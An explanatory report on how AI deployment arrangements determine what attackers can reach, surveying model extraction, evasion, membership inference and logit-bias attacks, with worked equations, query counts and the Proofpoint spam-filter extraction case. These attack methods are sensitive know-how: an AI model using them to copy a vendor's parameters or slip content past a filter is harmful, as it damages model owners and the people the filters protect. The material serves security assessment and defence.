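# How AI deployment choices determine which outputs and parameters an adversary can reach

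## Deployment options and the access each gives an attacker

An artificial intelligence (AI) model consists of an architecture, which specifies the sequence of calculations, and parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Deployment means putting the trained model to work in an organisation, for instance to filter email, check faces against identity documents or answer customers' questions. The way a model is deployed determines where its parameters are stored and who can send it inputs, and therefore much of what an attacker can see.

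Running a model on an input, called inference, currently requires unencrypted inputs, outputs and weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that the calculations work directly on these numbers, and that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet fast enough for large models. Some machine therefore holds a usable copy of the weights whenever the model runs, and whoever controls that machine starts with an advantage over anyone else trying to obtain them.

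Organisations obtain models in several ways. A cloud API (application programming interface) lets customers send inputs to a model on the provider's servers and receive its outputs. An on-premise product is a vendor's model, usually sealed or encrypted, that runs on machines the customer controls. An on-device model ships inside an app or appliance and runs on the user's hardware. Some vendors license a private model to a customer through a separate cloud account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it and run it with open-source code or pay a host to run it.

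### Location, parameters and operation

These arrangements differ in three separate ways, which are where the model runs, who may obtain its parameters, and who operates the surrounding software. Buyers often obscure these differences by summing up an arrangement in one word, such as "cloud", "open" or "on-premise".

"Open-source" describes code, so a company can run open-source serving software, the program that loads a model and handles requests, with weights that no outsider has seen. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to hide customers' prompts from a cloud provider, observes that the structure of a language model's operations is largely standard and often public, while the learned weights hold the provider's core intellectual property. A developer can also publish weights but keep the training data and training code private.

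An on-premise model runs in the customer's own server room but can still be proprietary, meaning that the vendor does not publish its parameters. In a reference architecture from the chipmaker NVIDIA, the provider of such a model keeps exclusive control of its weights and source code. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which assigns the responsibilities in this kind of deployment, the provider ships encrypted model files. A key authority releases the decryption key only to software that presents valid attestation evidence, a signed record from the hardware of which code is running. The weights then become readable inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates to keep code and data secret from the machine's owner. The customer decides which inputs go in and where the answers go, but never receives the key.

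The messaging company Slack used a closed model that Amazon's cloud business hosted in an "escrow" private cloud, an arrangement that fits none of the one-word labels. Slack explained in 2024 that most foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications, were closed, and that their makers did not like handing them to customers. Amazon acted as the broker. In a 2026 account of that first phase, Slack said that its data stayed private and that it could not access the vendor's weights. Amazon owned the hardware, the vendor owned the weights and Slack owned the application, and both Slack and the vendor had to trust Amazon.

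The amount of trust required depends on the host. Cohere's *Security Model*, documentation for a product that encrypts requests during inference, lists four parties in the path of an ordinary hosted request: the infrastructure provider, the serving software, the model provider and the service operator. In a conventional deployment, any of them could reach the customer's data, and the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. Cohere has a commercial interest in pointing this out, but the provider's access to memory follows from how servers work. Some hosts restrict their own access. For example, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, Amazon designed its Nitro System to keep its own operators out, and a third party has verified those controls.

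Two customers of the same model can also face different risks if they reach it through different operators, because whoever runs the interface can choose whether it returns scores with its answers, how many requests it accepts, and what it logs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish a cloud company that rents out machines, on which the model owner builds a service, from one that offers inference itself through an API, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google does with Vertex AI.

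### Outputs, side signals and parameters

An output is anything the model returns on purpose, such as a label ("spam"), a confidence score, a passage of text, the probabilities of individual tokens (words or fragments of words), or a summary of the model's reasoning. Side signals, which include response time, network packet size and memory traffic, leak out as the model runs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, uses the term "side channel" and adds power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, from which researchers have recovered simple neural networks. Parameters are the most valuable of the three to an attacker because, together with the architecture, they make up the model.

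The NIST taxonomy sorts attackers by what they know. In a black-box attack, the adversary has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit queries and read the answers. In a white-box attack, the adversary has full knowledge of the system. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, an attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have the parameters but not the training data. Vassilev and colleagues also note that whether a developer releases the weights openly or hosts the model behind an API affects which attacks are possible.

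These categories are too coarse for comparing deployments. The taxonomy defines white-box access in two ways. The general definition includes access to the training data, while the definition for attacks on a model's judgement requires only the architecture and parameters. A downloadable model with secret training data is therefore grey-box under the first definition and white-box under the second. The second is more useful to a buyer, because an attacker with the architecture and parameters can already run and study the model in private for as long as they like.

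"Query access" has a similar problem. For predictive models, which classify or forecast, the taxonomy groups attackers who receive only labels with those who receive confidence scores. An attacker can tell from a score whether a small change to the input helped, but often can't from a label. Vassilev and colleagues do acknowledge that access to generative models varies, since some interfaces return log-probabilities (the logarithm of each token's probability) or let the user make chosen tokens more or less likely. Those settings can differ between two products built on the same model.

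The "model control" category covers both public fine-tuning APIs, through which a customer trains a hosted model further on new examples, and openly accessible weights. A fine-tuning customer changes the parameters without seeing them, whereas someone who downloads the weights can see them all. The taxonomy also leaves attacks on the hosting platform to conventional cybersecurity. That is reasonable for a document about the statistical weaknesses of machine learning, but a buyer choosing between a cloud service and on-premises hardware needs to know who could copy the weights file.

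*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) divides access more finely, into queries that return a decision, queries that return scores, access to the exact model, and access to the whole pipeline with its training data and settings. It also distinguishes knowledge from access. If a company uses a public model, an attacker may know exactly which one without having access to the company's copy. For example, when an open-weight model is behind a hosted API, the API gives black-box access, but the attacker can download the same parameters elsewhere.

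None of these schemes fully captures the query budget, the number of inputs an attacker can submit before cost, limits or detection stop the attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. A provider that monitors its API might notice that many odd requests from one account, but it can't monitor queries to a model running on the attacker's own phone. *SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023), a study of on-device models, therefore assumes that the attacker faces no query limit.

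Atrey and colleagues sort on-device models by packaging. An app that carries the model as an ordinary file gives its user the inputs, outputs, probabilities, architecture and parameters. An app that encrypts the file, or embeds the model in the program's binary code, reveals only the inputs it collects and the answer, as long as the user cannot read the device's memory. The team sent random queries to small models that recognise six human activities from phone sensors, to measure how many of the possible answers an attacker could uncover. Packaging made little difference to how much leaked, but hiding the model slowed the attack because the black-box attacker did not know which of the collected inputs the model used. With 1,000 unused inputs mixed in, the time to attack a neural network rose from about 0.09 seconds to about 18 seconds. These were toy models, but an attacker who holds the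 device can easily wait 18 seconds.

### Goals and attackers

In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. Lohn (2020) demonstrated this in *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A common image classifier labelled a photograph of a university building a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After Lohn made small changes that left the picture looking the same to a human eye, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The code was no more than 20 lines long and ran in about a second.

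Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or building a working copy of it, from its outputs. Lohn and the NIST taxonomy both describe it as theft and as a step toward other attacks, which are easier to prepare with a copy of the model.

Membership inference means determining from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Lohn gives the example of a medical diagnosis service that gives diagnoses with higher confidence for patients whose files it was trained on, so an attacker can use the confidence to infer that a patient's file was in the training data.

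Model inversion reconstructs a typical input for a given output category. In face recognition, the attacker starts with a name and a random image, then adjusts the image until the model identifies it as that person. Vassilev and colleagues caution that the result resembles the training images but does not reproduce any one of them.

An outside user sees what the product shows, and sometimes less. For example, the sender of a malicious email may learn only whether it arrived. Bitton and colleagues also include attackers who never access the computer system but place an object in front of its camera.

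Another customer of the same vendor has more access. On a shared cloud service, this customer can query the same model through a legitimate account and may run programs on the same physical machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists administrators and other tenants (customers who share the hardware) among those who can leak information about a hosted model and influence its results. With an on-premise product, the other customer may own an identical copy. Lohn's castle attack relied on an exact copy of the target classifier, and he compares this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of its type. An attacker without the copy still has a good chance of making a similar classifier err, but forcing a particular error, such as the triceratops, is harder.

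The hosting company controls the machine and can access its memory unless the hardware prevents this. An insider may work for the vendor, the host or the buyer, and may hold credentials that no outside attacker could get. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want, from the start of training, to block even its own direct access to the weights. The vendor also sees the buyer as a possible attacker. NVIDIA lists the enterprise customer as "not trusted" with unencrypted weights, model keys and model internals, although the customer owns the building and may own the server.

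### The vendor's fears and the buyer's

A vendor mainly fears having its model stolen. A buyer fears being deceived, for example when a malicious file gets past the filter, and being exposed, for example when someone reads its prompts or learns whose records trained its model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat data confidentiality and model confidentiality as independent properties that need separate designs, so a system may have either or both.

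*SpliTEE* (2026), a proposal for private use of language models, describes keeping the weights from the user and the prompt from the provider as competing goals. According to the paper, ordinary remote hosting already keeps the weights from the user, though this sets aside the possibility that a user could work out the parameters from enough answers. Hiding the prompt from the host requires extra mechanisms.

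That machinery can protect the user's inputs while leaving the vendor's model exposed. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes an earlier design that splits the work between a trusted execution environment and a faster processor outside it. The design protects the inputs but exposes the weights to the outside processor, which is a problem for a vendor with a private model but not for a buyer using a published one. The same paper cites MLCapsule (2021) as evidence that one environment can protect both sides. MLCapsule runs the vendor's model in isolation on the user's device, so the inputs stay local and the parameters stay hidden.

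A cloud deployment can involve three parties who distrust one another. In an example from *Tyche* (2025), a user hides prompts from both the cloud company and the model owner, the model owner hides weights from the other two, and the cloud company trusts neither. Encrypting memory does not fully protect the prompt, because the model owner's software must read it and could send it to the owner. *Tyche* therefore encloses that software so that it has no direct channel out.

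NVIDIA's on-premise design stops a host administrator from reading memory and a thief from copying weights off the disk. NVIDIA acknowledges that the design does not protect against side channels, physical attacks, vulnerable inference code, or a malicious software image from the model provider, the last of which endangers only the buyer. Isolation also does not prevent evasion, because the model still answers the inputs it receives. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) compared the guarantees of seven large cloud providers, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and found that their promises about models rely on existing definitions of data privacy. Knowing that a service encrypts data at rest, in transit and in use gives a buyer little idea of how well the model resists attacks by a determined customer.

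By default, that is, without a break-in and before anyone adds a trusted execution environment, the parties can reach the following.

| Deployment | Ordinary user | Another customer | Machine's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary model behind a cloud API | Outputs that the interface returns; response times | The same kinds of output from the same model, through its own account | Vendor or host: inputs, outputs, parameters |
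| Proprietary model in a private cloud account | Outputs that the buyer's application shows | Outputs from its own deployment of the model | Cloud host: inputs, outputs, parameters in memory. The buyer sees inputs and outputs only |
| Sealed on-premise product | Outputs that the buyer passes on | Its own copy, to query and measure without supervision | Buyer: inputs, outputs, side signals, encrypted files, and parameters if it can read them from memory |
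| On-device model | Outputs and unlimited offline queries; parameters too if the file is unprotected | The same, on its own device | The user, who can also measure side signals and may be able to read memory |
| Open-weight model on the buyer's machines | Outputs that the buyer passes on; the published parameters by download | The published parameters by download, though not the buyer's later changes to them | Buyer: inputs, outputs, all parameters |
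| Open-weight model behind a host's API | Outputs that the interface returns; the published parameters by download | The same, through its own account | Host: inputs, outputs, all parameters |
| Open-source code with private weights, on the operator's machines | Outputs; the code and often the architecture | The same | Operator: inputs, outputs, all parameters |

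## Theory: what can be computed from labels, scores, gradients and weights

A model's answers depend on its parameters, so each answer narrows down what those parameters could be. A label such as "spam" rules out some parameter values, while a precise score gives an attacker an equation that the parameters must satisfy. How much an interface exposes depends largely on how many equations each query supplies and how exact they are.

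### Solving for a small model's parameters

A logistic regression classifier multiplies each of d input values by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the intercept), and converts the total t into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Since t = ln(p / (1 − p)), anyone who knows the input and the probability has one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the intercept. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can recover all of them with d + 1 queries, as long as no query's equation follows from the others.

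Suppose d = 2 and the secret model has weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1 and intercept 0.5. The attacker sends three inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and the attacker now has the whole model.

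If the interface returned only labels, with "yes" for any probability above one half, the three answers would be yes, yes and no. Many other models give the same answers, including one with weights 1 and −3 and an intercept of 1, so the attacker has to find the boundary where the label flips. The label changes between (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Ten queries locate the crossing at (0, 0.5) to within a thousandth. A second search, from (0, 1) to (1, 1), finds another boundary point at (0.25, 1), and the line through the two points is the boundary.

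That takes a little over 20 queries instead of three, and the attacker still doesn't have the whole model. Multiplying the weights and the intercept by 10 would make the model far more confident without changing any label, so the attacker can't determine their scale from labels alone.

The gap grows with the number of input dimensions, because an attacker who sees only labels needs roughly one search per dimension. For the two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues trained on public datasets, solving equations took 41 queries on average, while an earlier boundary-search method that needs only labels took about 2,050. An attacker who accepts a slightly imperfect copy can use fewer queries than boundary search. Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly trained a local copy and queried the points where it was least certain, and the copy matched the target on over 99 percent of inputs with 827 queries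 on average.

Small neural networks give equations that can't be solved directly, so the attacker searches for parameters that fit the answers. On a network with 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues reached 98.7 percent agreement using 2,225 queries and 99.96 percent using 11,125. With labels alone, they reached 99.2 percent using an average of 108,200 queries per network.

Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, need a different approach because their scores don't vary smoothly with the input. Every input that ends at the same leaf of the tree gets the same confidence score, so the score can identify the leaf. An attacker changes one feature at a time and checks when the score changes, which reveals where the tree splits. This works less well when several leaves share a label and a score.

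### The output matrix of a language model

A language model picks its next token from a vocabulary of V tokens. In the last step, it multiplies a hidden state, a list of h numbers computed from the text so far, by an output matrix W with V rows and h columns. This produces V raw scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. V is much larger than h. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, V is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192.

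Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns of W, however many entries the list has. If h were 2, all the lists would lie in one plane, and after seeing two independent lists, an attacker could write every later one as a combination of them. In general, an attacker can find h by counting the independent lists.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned this into a procedure in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The attacker sends more than h random prompts and stacks the returned logits into a matrix Q, which equals W times the matrix of hidden states. The rank of Q (its number of independent directions) is at most h, and equals h if the prompts produce varied enough hidden states and W has rank h. Rounding errors make the rank hard to determine directly, so the attacker computes the singular values of Q, which measure how much each direction contributes,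 and looks for the sharpest drop.

On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, the drop appeared at 2,047. On GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model used only 757 directions at its default precision.

The same calculation also recovers the output matrix W, but only as W·G, where G is an unknown invertible h-by-h matrix. More queries can't remove G entirely, because different weights can produce the same logits. If a developer multiplied W by an invertible matrix S and adjusted the earlier layers so that the hidden state was multiplied by the inverse of S, the logits would be identical. Carlini and colleagues proved that some of this ambiguity remains in all the common transformer designs. Normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden state, roughly halve the number of undetermined values, but the team had no efficient way to exploit that.

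The attacker recovers the model's width and one layer, the output matrix. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this matrix has about 131 million entries, or 2 percent of the model's parameters. The attack does not recover the attention and feed-forward layers that compute the hidden state, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach them. Their attack on production models needed extra steps because no commercial interface they knew of returned full logits.

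Later theoretical work has recovered inner layers, but only with access that ordinary users don't have. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention weights in a setting it describes as simplified and without immediate implications. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) shows how to build a copy of a one-layer transformer that computes exactly the same function. One step repeats a query with the sign of every input vector flipped. This leaves the attention weights unchanged, and subtracting the two outputs cancels the effect of the nonlinear layer. Real interfaces accept text rather than vectors, so users can't make the second query.

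*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) assumes that an attacker can send chosen vectors directly to one feed-forward block and read its raw output. The block's second derivatives are mixtures of terms that each contain one hidden weight vector. Hasan and Vassilev estimated these derivatives from 8,193 queries to a block in a small image model, then separated the mixtures to recover the directions of the weight vectors. The recovered directions had an average alignment with the true ones above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. After they fitted the block's other parameters, the model with the copied block agreed with the original on more than 92 percent of predictions.

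An API that returns labels or final logits doesn't offer this access. Hasan and Vassilev suggest it could arise where a deployment splits a model between machines. A buyer considering one of the split designs described earlier should therefore ask who can send inputs to each part and read its outputs.

An attacker who only wants a working copy doesn't need the original parameters. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) considers a table of a model's logits, with a row for each possible opening text and a column for each continuation and next token. If this table has low rank, a few openings determine how the model continues all the others. Learning such a model from samples of its text is computationally hard in the worst case, under a standard cryptographic assumption. With logit queries, the number of steps needed is polynomial in the rank, vocabulary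 size, text length and required accuracy.

Real models fit this description only approximately. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the result to approximate low rank, but its guarantee holds only if the approximation error shrinks quickly as the rank grows. In the paper's measurements of OLMo2-1b, an open model, the error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would require about 1,000 times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn to produce readable story fragments from a tiny model with 8 million parameters. The theorem is a reason to withhold full logits, but it doesn't show that anyone can copy a large commercial model this way.

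### Interfaces that return only the top scores

Commercial interfaces that return scores usually give them for only the K most likely tokens, where K is often 5 or 20. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much this hides at a single position in the text. They started with the case that is harder for an attacker, where the interface returns raw logits and the total needed to convert them into probabilities is unknown.

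The attacker then knows the top K logits and that every other logit is no higher than the lowest of these. Many probability distributions fit those facts, and together they form what the paper calls the identified set. The size of the set is the largest total variation distance between two of its members, meaning the most that they can disagree about the probability of any event. Write τ for the lowest visible logit and Z for the sum of e^logit over the visible tokens. The size is then

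U = (V − K)·e^τ / (Z + (V − K)·e^τ).

Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens and only the top two are visible, with exponentiated logits of 6 and 2, which sum to Z = 8. Each of the four hidden tokens can add anything from 0 to 2, so together they add at most 8, and their share of the probability is at most U = 8 / 16 = 0.5. The top token's probability could therefore be anywhere from 6 / 16 = 0.375 to 6 / 8 = 0.75.

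The paper's lower bound applies to the attacker's best guess, with error measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and grows as one distribution predicts another less well. In the six-token example, the hidden tokens could hold half the probability or none of it. Assigning them 20 percent balances the error between the two cases, at 0.223 in each. No amount of computation lets the attacker guarantee a smaller error from that one answer.

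Nie and colleagues applied the formula to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, after training it on school mathematics. With 20 of 151,936 tokens visible, U averaged 0.908 and the lower bound was 0.538. Even with 100 visible, U was 0.809.

These figures overstate the protection that many interfaces provide. If an interface returns normalised log-probabilities, the attacker can add up the visible probabilities and subtract the sum from 1 to get the hidden tokens' exact total probability. In the six-token example, visible probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 would leave 0.2, and the attacker would be unsure only how that 0.2 is split among the hidden tokens. In the Qwen experiment, the hidden tokens' total probability averaged 0.176 with 20 tokens visible, so the ambiguity was about a fifth of what it was with raw logits.

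Knowing the base model also helps an attacker. If the attacker assumes that later training raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1, U falls from 0.908 to 0.492. But this assumption can be wrong. In this experiment, later training changed the model so much that at 21 percent of positions, a hidden token's logit rose by more than 5.

The bound also covers only one position at a time. Low rank links positions, so an attacker who chooses queries carefully may recover scores that a single answer does not determine. For example, someone who already knew the output matrix could solve for the hidden state from about h well-chosen logits and then compute all the others. The paper leaves such adaptive attacks unresolved.

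Nie and colleagues distinguish recovering the distribution from copying a capability, and their experiments support this distinction. Their mathematics model solved 44.6 percent of test problems, compared with 4 percent for its base model. They trained copies from the same base and measured how much of this gain each one acquired. A copy trained on the top scores for the mathematics questions acquired 12 percent of the gain, one trained on full scores acquired 56 percent, and one trained on 2,000 written solutions acquired 96 percent.

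The copy trained on full scores closed 99 percent of the KL gap to the original on general text but acquired little more than half the skill. Its training data covered only the questions, not the original's worked solutions. A copy could also be further from the original and acquire more of the skill. Of two copies trained on general text with top scores, one closed 60 percent of the gap and acquired 7 percent of the skill, while the other acquired 28 percent despite ending up further from the original than a copy trained without any scores.

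In a second experiment on programming, top scores and full scores both transferred about 45 percent of the gain. These results come from a preprint that tested one small model family, using copies that started from the same base model as the original, so the percentages may not hold for a competitor copying a much larger model. Still, hiding scores does little to stop an attacker who can collect the model's written answers.

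Scores can also expose the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the largest final-layer logits retained information about background attributes of the input that a user might expect to stay hidden. In two of its tests, the accuracy of inferring these attributes from the logits began to level off at around 5,000 queries. This leak could matter if an application shows scores to people who are not supposed to see the full input.

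### Gradients and queries

An attacker preparing an evasion attack wants to know how the score changes when each part of the input changes. The gradient is the list of these rates of change, and for an image it shows whether to raise or lower each pixel. Someone with the weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass, which works through the model's calculations in reverse order.

A gradient also contains information about the parameters. In logistic regression, the gradient of the total t with respect to the input is the list of weights, so an interface that returned it along with the probability would expose all d + 1 parameters in one query. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradients were enough to copy a two-layer neural network almost exactly.

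An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient from scores. In the central-difference method, the attacker queries the model once with one input value raised by a small amount δ and once with it lowered by δ, then divides the difference between the two scores by 2δ. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so at two queries per value, one gradient takes 301,056 queries. An attack with ten steps would need about three million.

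If the interface returns only labels, the attacker has to go back to searching for the decision boundary, because a small change to the input usually leaves the label unchanged.

Black-box methods now need fewer queries because an attack rarely needs the exact gradient. One approach changes all the pixels at once in a random pattern and measures the slope in that direction with two queries. Averaging many patterns, each weighted by its slope, gives an estimate of the gradient that is correct on average but noisy. Fifty patterns take 100 queries and capture a small part of the gradient, but the attacker needs only a direction that lowers the score.

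Neighbouring pixels often affect the score in similar ways, so the attacker can also change them together in blocks. Blocks of 8 by 8 pixels reduce the number of adjustable values from 150,528 to 2,352, and a central-difference estimate then takes 4,704 queries. The attacker can also skip the estimate and try changes directly, keeping those that move the score the right way. With such reductions, the NIST taxonomy's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for many attacks is plausible, although central differences alone would suggest that such attacks are impractical.

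A third option is to copy the model first and compute gradients on the copy. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on model inversion, using a face-recognition model with 40 people and images of 10,304 pixels. Reconstructing one face through the interface took about 20,600 queries, or roughly two per pixel, so all 40 would have taken around 800,000. They instead used 41,216 queries to build a close copy and reconstructed all 40 faces from it offline, with results that looked the same as those from the original model. A copy made for evasion can be much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues describe concurrent work in which a substitute with about 80 percent accuracy produced inputs that often fooled the target.

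Central differences don't work on text, because there is no small step from one word to the next. But an attacker with the weights can compute gradients for the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model, and use them to choose which words to try.

### Membership inference

Membership inference uses the same outputs to infer which records were in the training data. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, describe it as a game in which the trainer randomly includes one of two records and the attacker guesses which. Random guessing succeeds half the time, and the attacker's advantage is its improvement over that rate, scaled so that always guessing correctly gives an advantage of 1.

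In Lohn's medical example, the model might give the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99 for a patient in the training data and 0.80 for a similar patient who wasn't. An attacker who sees the scores can tell the two apart, but both patients get the same label.

With labels alone, the simplest attack is to guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. If the model is right on all its training records and 80 percent of new ones, the attacker guesses correctly 60 percent of the time on an equal mix of the two, an advantage of 20 percent. The attacker can also alter a record repeatedly and use how often the label stays the same in place of the missing score, but this takes many queries per record.

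An attacker with the weights can compute any score, so the best attack with weights is at least as good as the best attack with scores, but it may not be much better. If training ends at parameters θ with probability proportional to e^(−L/T), where L is the total error on the training records and T sets the amount of randomness, then adding a record with error ℓ multiplies this probability by e^(−ℓ/T) and a constant that doesn't depend on θ. The odds that the record was included then depend on θ only through ℓ, so an attacker who knows the constant could calculate them from an exact score and would gain nothing from the weights. Real training doesn't follow this formula, so gradients and internal values may reveal more.

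To judge whether a document was in a language model's training data, an attacker wants the probability the model assigns to each token in it. An attacker with the weights can compute all of these in one run of the model. OpenAI's API once returned log-probabilities for the tokens in a prompt, but Carlini and colleagues report that the company removed this option. If an API returns log-probabilities only for generated tokens, the attacker has to submit the document one prefix at a time, and learns the next token's probability only when that token is among the K most likely.

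In Liu and colleagues' list of interfaces, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini return up to 20 probabilities and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service returns 5. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude return none.

A model can repeat its training data even if its vendor has evidence that membership risk is low. Liu and colleagues prove that neither risk implies the other. Membership inference depends on how much training raised the likelihood of a passage, whereas extraction of training data depends on how likely the model is to produce the passage. A model may readily recite a famous copyrighted book even if including one more copy in the training data made little difference. Reciting it also requires only text output, so removing scores doesn't prevent it.

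Protecting training records doesn't protect parameters either. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, is a common defence against membership inference. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a model that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero satisfies it perfectly, but an attacker could still recover those zeros by solving equations. In some models, the parameters include training records. The team extracted one such model, a classifier of handwritten digits, and recovered recognisable images of individual training digits.

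### Assumptions about precision and access

The equation-solving results assume precise answers, so rounding is an obvious defense. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places did not affect their attack on multiclass classifiers. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but the attack still did far better than one using only labels. For some decision trees, rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack.

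Hasan and Vassilev found that rounding and random noise disrupted their method until they changed the size of the steps between queries. Average alignment then returned to about 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise. A vendor that tests a defence only against a fixed attack may therefore overestimate how well the defence works.

Most of these results also assume that the attacker controls the exact numbers entering the model. Many services convert raw input into features first, and the boundary search for labels doesn't work if the attacker can't vary those features directly. Training a local copy depends less on that control. On the linear models in Tramèr and colleagues' tests, it worked about as well when the service did the conversion.

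The attacker usually also needs to know the type of model, but when only a few types are plausible, the attacker can collect one set of answers and try each type against it. Hasan and Vassilev's attack requires more information, including the exact width of the hidden layer and the kind of nonlinear function it uses.

The theorems on language models don't account for a query budget. They show that the number of queries grows as a power of the model's size, which can still mean more queries than anyone could afford or a provider would allow. The bound on top-K interfaces describes only what one answer hides, not what an attacker could learn from millions of answers.

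## Experiments on commercial services that return scores or accept training data

Proofpoint sells a filter that scores incoming email for spam before a company's mail server delivers it. In 2019, the filter wrote its scores into each email's header, a block of technical information that most mail programs hide. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019), the published code from a security conference talk, used a collection of scored emails to train a copy of the filter.

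Headers normally go to the recipient, but a sender could obtain them by writing to a nonexistent address. If the filter passed the message on, the company's mail server could return it in a bounce message with the scores attached. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), customers could prevent this by turning on recipient verification, which stops mail to unknown addresses before it reaches the mail server.

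PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reposts a case study from the security organisation MITRE, describes how the researchers built and used the copy. They chose a score that usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer emails, and trained a neural network to predict it from the words in each message. They then used the copy offline to find words that changed the score. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised it, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it.

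NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in its public database of security flaws, states that an attacker could use the copy to write emails that receive better scores. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the researchers did bypass the live system, but doesn't include how many emails got through.

Proofpoint disputed the practical effect and rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 for severity. It said that the copied score was an intermediate value not used directly to block spam, that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also ran a second engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but an email with a good intermediate score might not be delivered. The evidence that the researchers copied a score is therefore stronger than the evidence that they defeated the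 whole product.

### Five scores and a bias setting

Some language-model APIs used to offer two settings that together let a customer recover every logit cheaply. One returned the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The other, logit bias, let a customer add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the model picked a token. Developers use logit bias to ban a word, for example, or to keep answers within a fixed format. OpenAI accepted biases from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens.

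A list of the top five tokens normally says nothing about the individual scores of the other 100,000 or so. But with a large enough bias, a customer could push any four tokens into the list beside the token that was already most likely, which served as a reference. If the bias is B, the returned log-probabilities of a chosen token and the reference token are y and y_R, and their original logits are z and z_R, then

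z − z_R = y − y_R − B.

Suppose the bias is 20 and the chosen token's returned log-probability is 13 higher than the reference token's. Its original logit was then 7 lower than the reference token's. Converting logits into log-probabilities shifts both values by the same amount, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

Each query gives four logits relative to the reference, so a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues used this method to get the full logits for their low-rank calculation, described earlier. They reduced the number of requests further by making the model generate several tokens per request, each with its own list of scores. To find only the model's width (the length of its hidden state), they needed logits for slightly more tokens than the width, not for the whole vocabulary.

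The team tested five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024, with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

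OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the team not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the team also recovered the output matrix, with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.0007 after allowing for the ambiguity that no number of queries can remove. To protect the weights of the other three models, the team did not attempt this on them, and it deleted the attack data.

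The attacks cost little but need many queries. Finding the width of a GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million queries, which a provider could notice or block with a rate limit. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning the output layer, but the width gives a competitor a clue to the model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret.

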